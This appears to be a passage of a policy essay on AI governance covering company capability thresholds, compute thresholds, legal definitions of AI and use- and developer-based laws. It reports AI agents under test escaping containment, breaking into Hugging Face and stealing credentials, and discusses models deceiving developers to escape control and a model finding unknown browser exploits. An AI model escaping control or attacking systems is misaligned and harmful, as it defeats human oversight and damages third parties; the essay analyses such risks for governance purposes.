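Hugging Face's defence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's views better. They recommend resilience, which means preparing society to detect and absorb shocks it can't predict. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company first noticed the attack with AI that sorts security alerts, then used AI agents to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company had seen no sign that the intruder had tampered with its public models. So outside limits contained some of the damage,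 but only after the attacking agents had stolen the credentials.

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that their economic and safety arguments barely overlap, so someone can accept one and reject the other. That now looks reasonable. The evidence from software supports their economic argument, at least in outline. Their safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of making a system's goals match what people intend, and that control doesn't even seem particularly hard. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response to their essay, oliviahelens considers technical progress on alignment urgent. One escape doesn't prove that control is hard, since OpenAI may simply have controlled its system badly. But if control is easy and one of the richest AI companies still failed at it, we can't count on companies' own incentives to keep AI under control.

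### Which effects have to wait for adoption

How long an effect takes depends largely on how many people have to change what they do before it can happen.

| Effect | Who has to use AI first | Likely delay after the capability exists |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth across the economy | Most firms and public services | Years or decades |
| Higher output at one company | Its own staff, including those who check the work | Months, if the company is keen |
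| Faster AI research | The few companies that build AI | Possibly short |
| Serious misuse | One person or small group with enough skill | Short, once they have access |
| Harm by agents during tests | Only the developer | None |

The delays are rough judgements, and the one for misuse is particularly uncertain because the biology trial suggests that a person's lack of skill can limit what they do with a very capable model. The bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, such as limits on computing and the need for real-world data, may also slow AI research.

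For growth and jobs, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a new capability is a poor guide to when the effects will arrive, and figures on use are a better one. For misuse and accidents in testing, figures on use may arrive too late. A developer has to find out what a system can do before giving it tools and a network connection, and if the system is good at hacking, the developer has to make the test environment more secure first. Several AI companies' safety rules are meant to work this way.

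None of this makes AGI a milestone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had to be good at hacking and badly contained, but they could have done the same damage even if they had been bad at unrelated tasks, such as booking a holiday.

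## Rules triggered by capability or computing power

AI companies' own safety rules mostly apply when a model gains a particular dangerous ability, such as hacking or helping someone make a weapon. Lawmakers have more often based rules on the amount of computation used in training. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a rule or safeguard begins to apply, and a compute threshold is a stated number of arithmetic operations at which one begins to apply.

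### From a feared harm to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for its most dangerous models. The rules are meant to prevent disasters that would kill or badly injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. For example, terrorists with little training could cause such a disaster by making a known germ, but they would need help. OpenAI therefore sets a threshold, which it calls "High", at the point where a model can give that help.

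Researchers can't ask novices to make a weapon, so OpenAI tests this ability indirectly. It asks the model about each stage of the process, from the first idea to the release of the germ, including how to fix failed laboratory procedures. It also checks whether the model can order ingredients online. For the automated tests, OpenAI decides in advance which score suggests that a model may have reached the threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can commission slower studies, such as laboratory trials.

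A group of senior OpenAI staff, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores with other evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. A High model must have adequate safeguards before release, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring of users. OpenAI also has a higher threshold, "Critical", at which it requires safeguards during development, because a model that dangerous could do harm before its release.

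In biology, the test is probably the weakest part of this process. Models that outscored experts on biology benchmarks gave novices no clear advantage in the 2025 laboratory trial, so a high score may make a model seem more dangerous than it is.

OpenAI sets thresholds only for abilities that meet five conditions. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm. The harm must be on the scale described above, either immediate or impossible to repair, and new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. OpenAI dropped political persuasion from the framework because it didn't fit these conditions, and gradual job losses wouldn't fit them either. Figures on AI use would come too late for the kinds of harm that do fit.

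### What the companies' thresholds measure

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar rules. The table compares OpenAI's thresholds with those in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and in the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps novices make known weapons (High); helps an expert create a highly dangerous new one, or makes one without people (Critical) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training; replaces scarce specialists in creating new weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase the expected severe harm |
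| Hacking | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets (High); finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems (Critical) | No separate threshold | Helps with major attacks enough to increase the expected severe harm |
| AI research | Worth a good mid-career engineer to every OpenAI researcher (High); automates the research fully or makes it about five times as fast (Critical) | Replaces all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Greatly speeds up AI progress, or fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI |

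None of these thresholds refers to AGI, although OpenAI's framework opens with the mission of making AGI benefit everyone, and the earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave getting "closer to AGI" as a reason for more care. The thresholds for AI research are the closest to an AGI threshold. Anthropic's applies if its models could replace its entire research staff for no more than five times the cost, which resembles an economic definition of AGI restricted to one occupation. It is also close to one of the milestones that Helen Toner would like people to name instead of AGI.

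Many of the thresholds combine capability with utility because they describe uplift, or how much more a particular kind of attacker could do with the model. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, for example, requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning compared with what they could do without the model. Whether a model crosses that threshold depends partly on who the novices are and what help they already have.

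Whether a model crosses a capability threshold can depend on what it is compared with. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a baseline of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If the companies compared each new model with its predecessor instead, a series of small improvements might never cross a threshold. Yet five successive models that each made an attacker 20% more likely to succeed than the one before would together multiply the attacker's chances by about 2.5.

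Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI depends even more on use. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately good at acting alone and at deception. A company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model more permissions. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, that would increase the model's power without making it more capable.

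OpenAI's hacking thresholds are closer to pure capability thresholds, since they mostly describe what a model can do without human help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls the High threshold vague and points out that AI might greatly help human hackers before it automates their work. A threshold based on how much a model helps hackers would cover this but be harder to test.

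### OpenAI's hacking thresholds in 2026

OpenAI warned in December 2025 that its coming models would probably reach the High level for hacking. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% in August on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into practice systems to find hidden text. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. OpenAI decided to prepare as though every new model could reach the High level, and in February 2026 it treated a model as High for the first time.

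On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical. The test results had come in over the previous few days. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments and limits on network access.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI cited both the findings about Astra and its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so we can't attribute the whole slowdown to the threshold.

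OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra was Critical. Experts had tested the model on a well-defended browser and operating system. The model found unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of the operating system.

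OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release two days later. OpenAI gave Astra's most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers first, with wider access for defenders to follow. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden hacking help, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Separate software monitors users for misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

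The case is less reassuring about whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI had not yet specified them, but it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, it announced a revision only after finding that Astra might be Critical, and it continued some work on Astra under the new controls. OpenAI was therefore deciding what the rule required after the rule had begun to apply, although the stricter requirements it set in August could count as compliance.

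Still, the hacking threshold limited who could use Astra and for what. OpenAI talked to journalists about the AGI era at the launch, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but these restrictions would have applied whether or not Astra was AGI.

### Anthropic's thresholds for weapons

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher one. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage.

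The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. A model that made the team much faster would not cross the threshold if the team still needed the specialist.

In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) worded the higher threshold differently. A model only had to "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support, but the weapon had to be able to do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic changed both parts in May to match the danger it had in mind more closely. The revision made the threshold easier to cross in one respect and harder in another, so we can't infer from a finding of "not reached" in September whether the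 same model would have crossed the February version.

The evidence for such a finding is also weaker than the evidence about Astra. OpenAI could show that a model had crossed a hacking threshold by having it break into a real browser. Nobody can run the equivalent test with a new germ, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

If Anthropic's models cross the higher threshold, the company promises to extend its current protections to more kinds of request. Those protections include both software that blocks dangerous questions and rewards for outsiders who find ways around it. The company also promises to identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and advise governments on how to detect them. It recommends further measures for the whole industry, including security that can stop well-funded attackers from stealing a model, but does not promise to meet those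 recommendations unconditionally.

### When the tests stop working

A test becomes much less informative once models approach full marks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also suspected that Astra's training data had included some of the answers. It therefore built a replacement from 20 more recent serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. While taking this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

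Replacing tests works well in hacking, because software companies keep producing programs with new flaws. It is slower and more expensive in biology. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on a fixed set of tests, because the tests could miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and instead required a convincing argument that each model was still far enough from a threshold. But arguments are harder to check than scores. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its AI research threshold, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

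Results also depend on the harness, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. OpenAI tries to measure the most an attacker could get out of a model. It tests a version that rarely refuses, at the strongest settings and with the best supporting software, and treats the result as a lower bound because somebody may build better software later. This is sensible, but companies don't always test so thoroughly. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering.

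A margin of safety can partly make up for this. Google DeepMind sets alert levels that a model should reach before it reaches a threshold. Anthropic once wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six in scale below a threshold, but concluded that its methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence. If companies can't tell how far a model is from a threshold, they may have to add safeguards before they are sure they need them, as OpenAI did in February when it treated a model as High capability.

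### Who judges, and who can change the rules

OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, tested Astra against it and decided the safeguards were good enough for release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one senior officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. Both companies gain commercially if they find a model safe to sell.

They don't always reach the answer that suits them. The Critical finding delayed parts of Astra's development and limited what OpenAI could sell, although it may also have impressed some customers. Assessments also depend on having staff to do them. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed.

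Outside reviewers are the obvious remedy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk assessment but agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains a review by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model. The February policy requires Anthropic to have an external review only if a report covers a model above the AI research threshold and leaves out important information. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough.

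A company can also keep a threshold but change what it commits to do when a model passes it. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, it could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 it dropped the general pledge. It now promises to delay only in certain situations involving its most capable models, mainly those that could dramatically speed up AI research. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. That promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. Another is when it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk, but it has not yet matched them.

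Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most advanced models, and the careful one will have less influence and do less safety research. OpenAI has a weaker clause of the same kind, which lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and judge that the overall risk won't rise much.

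This is a reasonable argument against a promise that one company makes alone, and a promise that a company would break under pressure is worth little anyway. But the old pledge was supposed to hold despite competition. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin includes the change in a list of complaints that thezvi discusses. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but any company can do that with or without a policy.

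The objection applies to voluntary rules, not to capability thresholds themselves. A legislature could put the same thresholds into a law that companies couldn't rewrite, but the law would need tests that a regulator could run and a court could understand. Lawmakers have mostly avoided this difficulty by basing rules on the amount of computation instead.

### Counting computation

The computation used to train a model is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act starts at 10^26 FLOP,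 ten times as much, and its fuller duties apply only to developers with high revenue. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit both sets of rules.

For an ordinary language model, a good estimate of the total is

computation ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the network and D is the number of pieces of text, or tokens, that it processes in training. The 6 appears because each value takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software corrects it. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion adjustable values, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

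Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can estimate how much compute a model will use before training starts, when no one can yet test the model. Outsiders can check the figure against records of how many chips ran and for how long. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold spares small companies. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 about $140 million.

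In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argues that the link between computation and risk is too weak and changes too quickly. Small recent models often beat large older ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, outperformed Falcon 180B, released a year earlier, with only about a fifth of the computation by the formula above. Better training data can improve a model without much extra computation, and a developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers. Tools and longer reasoning improve what a model can do after training.

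Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 probably took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier, even though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had put more effort into reinforcement learning after the main stage of training, where a given amount of computation brought larger gains. A threshold between the two models' training totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, so this may have been a temporary exception to the pattern of more capable models using more training computation.

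A fixed computing threshold becomes less accurate over time in two ways. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP four years later, so a developer could build an equally dangerous model without coming near the threshold. Computation also gets cheaper, so a growing number of ordinary models exceed the threshold. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification", in which what a law measures diverges from what lawmakers care about.

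Heim and Koessler accept much of this. They want compute thresholds to serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and they don't think compute alone should determine which safeguards a model needs. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer mainly pays for some extra tests and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is more serious. The European law partly deals with this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold and change the threshold itself.

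Hooker would prefer thresholds that move with the field, for instance by covering the models that used the most computation each year, together with an index that combines several measures of risk. A moving threshold would avoid covering a growing number of ordinary models, but it would still miss a small model that is unusually dangerous. Computation seems adequate for deciding whom to ask for test results. It would have been a poor basis for deciding who should get Astra's hacking functions, because nobody could have told from a count of operations that the model could break into a well-defended browser.

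### Thresholds for risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes starting from the amount of risk that society will accept. Other industries already do this. Aviation regulators, for example, expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. A risk threshold for AI might limit the chance per year that a model contributes to a disaster.

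Suppose n groups a year attempt a biological attack, and each has a probability p of success without AI. A model multiplies that probability by u for the groups that manage to use it, and a share s of them get past its safeguards. If the law allows it to add at most r disasters a year, the condition is

n × p × (u − 1) × s ≤ r

Suppose 20 groups each have a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster in any year, and the most extra risk allowed is one disaster in 1,000 years. A model without safeguards may then make each group at most 1.5 times as likely to succeed. If safeguards keep nine in ten groups from getting the model's help, it may make the rest up to 6 times as likely to succeed. The calculation shows where to set a capability threshold and how much more capable a model can be with good safeguards.

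It also shows the main difficulty, which is that nobody knows most of these numbers. With 200 groups instead of 20 and no safeguards, the model could raise each group's chances by no more than 5%. Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide individual cases. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

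The companies have moved some way in this direction. Anthropic now recommends that developers argue that a model won't make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which is a claim about risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes new "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also mentions that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But OpenAI's framework only requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, which, according to the commentary on its 2025 rewrite, leaves the necessary level of assurance very unclear. If OpenAI stated even a rough limit on risk, outsiders could ask it to explain why refusing 91.5% of attempts to trick Astra, together with its monitoring, was enough.

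## How law defines AI, and rules that follow the use or the developer

Thresholds for capability or computation apply to a few of the most advanced models. Lawmakers also want to regulate simpler programs, such as ones that decide who gets a loan, and they usually begin by defining "AI". The law doesn't cover programs outside that definition, no matter how much harm they do.

### The word "AI" in law

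Many laws borrow from a definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2023. In the revised version, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These outputs serve explicit or implicit objectives and can influence physical or virtual surroundings. Under this definition, AI systems differ in how independently they work and how far they adapt after release.

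The European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same words but makes independence and adaptation part of the definition itself. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide it into seven elements:

- The system is machine-based, meaning that it runs on hardware and software.
- It has some autonomy. A program that turns a user's input into an output that nobody exactly specified has enough.
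- It may adapt by continuing to learn after release. Because of the word "may", a system that never adapts can still qualify.
- It has objectives. Developers can state these explicitly, or the system can acquire them implicitly from its training data.
- It infers how to generate its outputs. The Commission takes this to mean mainly that developers built it with machine learning, or by encoding knowledge for it to reason with.
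- It produces such things as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
- Its outputs can influence physical or virtual surroundings.

Much ordinary software meets most of these conditions, so inference is the main condition that separates AI from other software. A spreadsheet formula that adds up a month's sales does not meet this condition, because a person wrote the rule and the computer only follows it. A chatbot clearly does, because its developers trained it to predict the next piece of text, which the Commission lists as a form of machine learning, and nobody wrote its answers in advance.

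Logistic regression, a statistical method that many lenders use to score loan applicants, is harder to classify. An invented example with two pieces of information about the applicant would be

chance of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = −3 + 0.8 × (missed payments) + 1.5 × (debts ÷ yearly income)

Someone who has missed two payments and owes half a year's income has z = −0.65, which gives a 34% chance of default. The finished formula fits in one spreadsheet cell, but a computer found the numbers −3, 0.8 and 1.5 by fitting the formula to thousands of past loans. The Commission describes machine learning in much the same way, as learning from data how to achieve an objective.

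Nevertheless, the Commission seems to put logistic regression outside the definition. It grants that such models can infer, but says they don't go beyond "basic data processing", and it treats many years of established use as a sign of this. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), which responds to an earlier draft of the guidelines, argues that logistic regression falls within the definition. That seems right on the wording of the Act. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so if the Commission's view prevails, a bank could avoid the duties by choosing an older method, though a refusal would matter just as much to the applicant. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

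Other examples are just as hard to reconcile. The Commission counts "search and optimisation methods" as AI techniques, yet excludes a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by fixed rules. It includes early medical programs built from doctors' knowledge, although the Act's preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), written by lawyers for Data Protection Report, finds no obvious logic behind the examples in the draft. John McCarthy is said to have complained that people stop calling a program AI once it works, and treating long use as evidence that something isn't AI comes close to making that habit official.

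Policymakers often define AI by comparing it with people. According to *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a 2020 study by P. M. Krafft and colleagues, *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, found that AI researchers more often favoured definitions based on what a system technically does, while policymakers more often used definitions based on humanlike performance. Krafft and colleagues suggest that this might direct policymakers' attention towards future threats. Definitions based on humanlike performance could leave out a credit-scoring formula, which doesn't think like a person but already affects who can buy a house. The American bills on superintelligence define it by comparison with people, while the EU's definition of AI does not.

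The legal scholar Jonas Schuett argues in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2023) that lawmakers should not use the term AI to set the scope of a law, because every existing definition covers too much or too little, or is too vague to apply. He advises them to start from the risk they want to reduce and name its source, which might be a technique (such as reinforcement learning), a use (such as facial recognition), or an ability (such as acting on the physical world). A law on credit scoring could then apply to every automated score, and courts would not have to decide whether logistic regression counts as AI.

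### Rules that follow the use

The EU's AI Act partly does what Schuett recommends. It defines AI broadly, but most of its duties depend on what a system is for, so the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements. The Act bans a few uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons, and lists others as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, marking exams, policing and border control. A company that sells a system for a high-risk use must manage the system's risks, check its training data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The employer or bank that uses the system must follow the seller's instructions and assign a competent person to oversee it.

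These duties depend on the system's "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider has in mind. The guidelines distinguish this from the system's objective. An assistant's objective might be to answer questions about documents accurately, whether its provider intends it for recipes or job applications, but only the use for job applications would be high-risk.

Companies were due to comply with most of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. The rules were delayed partly because the detailed technical standards weren't ready. Rules that depend on use need a lot of this detail, because checking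 a border-control system for errors differs from checking a system that marks exams.

California regulated a much narrower use. Its "No Robo Bosses Act", which became law on 30 September 2026 according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), stops employers from disciplining or dismissing people based solely on a computer's output. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* reports that from July 2027, an employer that relies "primarily" on an automated system for such a decision must have a person corroborate the output, using the information behind it or other evidence such as personnel records. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer can't use it. The employer must also give the employee a written notice, and the employee can ask for a description of the personal data involved.

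The bill hardly needed to define AI. As introduced in February, it covered any "computational process" that makes a decision or helps a person make one, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026). Even a spreadsheet formula might count. So broad a definition would be absurd in a general AI law, but it does little harm in a law about dismissals, because a worker who loses a job over a faulty spreadsheet has as much reason to want a person to review the decision as one who loses a job because of AI.

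The range of uses mattered more. In 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader version of the bill, which also covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions. HR Dive quotes his complaint about "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the 2026 bill, and his office's press release for it emphasises only that employers should not "rely entirely on robo bosses to fire or discipline workers".

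The case for regulating uses is that harm depends on the setting. A language model's misreading may do far more harm in a job application than in a recipe. Use-based rules also last longer than thresholds, because an unfair dismissal does the same harm after a better model comes out. They can also produce evidence that no laboratory test provides. For example, a companion law in California requires employers who announce mass layoffs due to automation to state which jobs and functions they are automating, and the state will publish summaries.

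But a general model has no single use. Its developer can't foresee everything customers will do with it, and neither can legislators, who mostly know less about AI. Attackers don't declare their intended purpose, so a list of regulated uses has little effect on someone who wants help with a weapon. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before anyone had used them commercially.

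In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) add that some dangers arise during training. If a model has learned to deceive people, its users probably can't detect this and may be the people it deceives, so it makes little sense to put the main responsibility on them.

Ball, a policy analyst, and Ramakrishnan, a law professor, also think that use-based rules can be more burdensome than rules for models. Their example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services, and it counted small steps towards a decision as decisions. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees it, might have had to write both documents. This is a good objection to the Texas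 bill, but not to every use-based rule. California avoids the problem by regulating only discipline and dismissal.

### Rules that follow the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that build the most advanced AI, which they compare to banks rather than drug makers. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through anything its maker does later. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the whole bank. The safety of AI models also depends on how the company is run, because it keeps changing them and has to defend them against new attacks.

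A rule for companies can also cover dangers that don't come from any particular model. For example, a company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems.

It also avoids some awkward questions about models. A law based on training computation has to specify whether to count failed training runs, generating artificial training data, and any learning that continues after release. A law that applies to each new model has to define "new", which is hard because developers constantly adjust and combine old models. Capability thresholds also give a company a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one would bring it under the law.

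Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would therefore cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Companies already keep accounts, and their budgets change more slowly than their models. A company could try to split its spending between subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have long experience of treating related companies as one, and very few companies are large enough to try.

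However, their sample law still has to define which research it covers. It covers models meant to show reasoning or adaptability "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", which brings back the problem of defining AGI. A court would have to decide what typical human cognition is, and a company could deny that it was aiming for it. This dispute would probably matter less than one over whether AGI exists, because a company that spends a billion dollars on general-purpose models would have trouble denying its aims.

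Illinois combines the two approaches. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", which are those that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of them, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

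From 2028, each large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and hire an auditor every year to check that the developer complies with the law. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish the auditor's report, with redactions for trade secrets and security. It must also regularly send a state agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, which matters because harm can occur before release.

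Audits under this law partly address the objection that AI companies judge themselves, because an auditor could report that a company had ignored its own threshold. But the company still writes the threshold and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Such an audit would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause.

The law also counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours, but these mostly involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The one exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape control and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI treated the attack on Hugging Face as serious enough to slow its own work, but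 the attack would probably not have qualified unless the agents' behaviour fell under this exception.

A proposal in Lawfare would regulate developers through an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Developers could appeal to a government supervisor and then to a federal court. The body could presumably revise its rules faster than a legislature, but critics worry that the companies would control it.

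### Small developers

The main weakness of rules based on a developer's size is that a small firm may build or adapt a dangerous model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could focus on a few companies because better models had needed ever more computing power and energy, which are scarce and easy to track. If that changes, regulators would have to watch more companies. At the rate of progress Epoch AI estimated, a model that costs $1 billion to train would cost about $16 million to match four years later, even if chips didn't get cheaper. Adapting a model someone else has released can cost far less.

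Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly states in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this problem. They think strict limits on who may own or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

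Still, the large developers will usually reach a dangerous capability first. If the law makes them disclose it, governments may have a few years to prepare before small firms can reproduce it. That is a good argument for regulating large developers early, although it leaves open what to do once small firms catch up.

### One model under every kind of rule

Suppose that in 2028 a company called Alder, with revenue of $4 billion, trains a general model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Brook, a Dublin firm with twelve employees, trains the model a little further on old job applications and sells it as a tool for scoring applicants. Cask, a retailer with shops in Dublin and California, buys the tool to screen applicants. A Cask manager in California then uses it to score existing staff from their records and dismisses the ten with the lowest scores.

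| Rule | What triggers it | When | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Training that takes more than 10^25 FLOP | Once Alder knows that training will pass the threshold | Alder |
| Alder's own capability thresholds | A dangerous ability, such as hacking | When tests find it | Alder |
| Illinois's law for large developers | Training above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Every year, and before each release | Alder and its auditor |
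| EU high-risk list | Brook's decision to sell the model for hiring | Before sale, then throughout use | Brook, then Cask |
| California's law on dismissals | Cask's reliance on the scores to dismiss staff | At each dismissal | Cask |

Only the last two rules concern the people who apply for jobs or lose them. Alder could pass every test for weapons and hacking and get its auditor's full approval, while Brook's tool rejected good applicants for gaps in their careers.

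Brook is far too small for most rules about models or developers. Commission guidance suggests that a firm that modifies a general model takes on the duties of a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. Here that would be 10^26 operations, and Brook used perhaps a millionth of that. But Brook has given a general model a high-risk purpose, so under the EU's Act it becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It must check the tool for bias and document it before selling it, however few people it employs. In Dublin, Cask must tell applicants about the tool and have a competent person oversee the scores.

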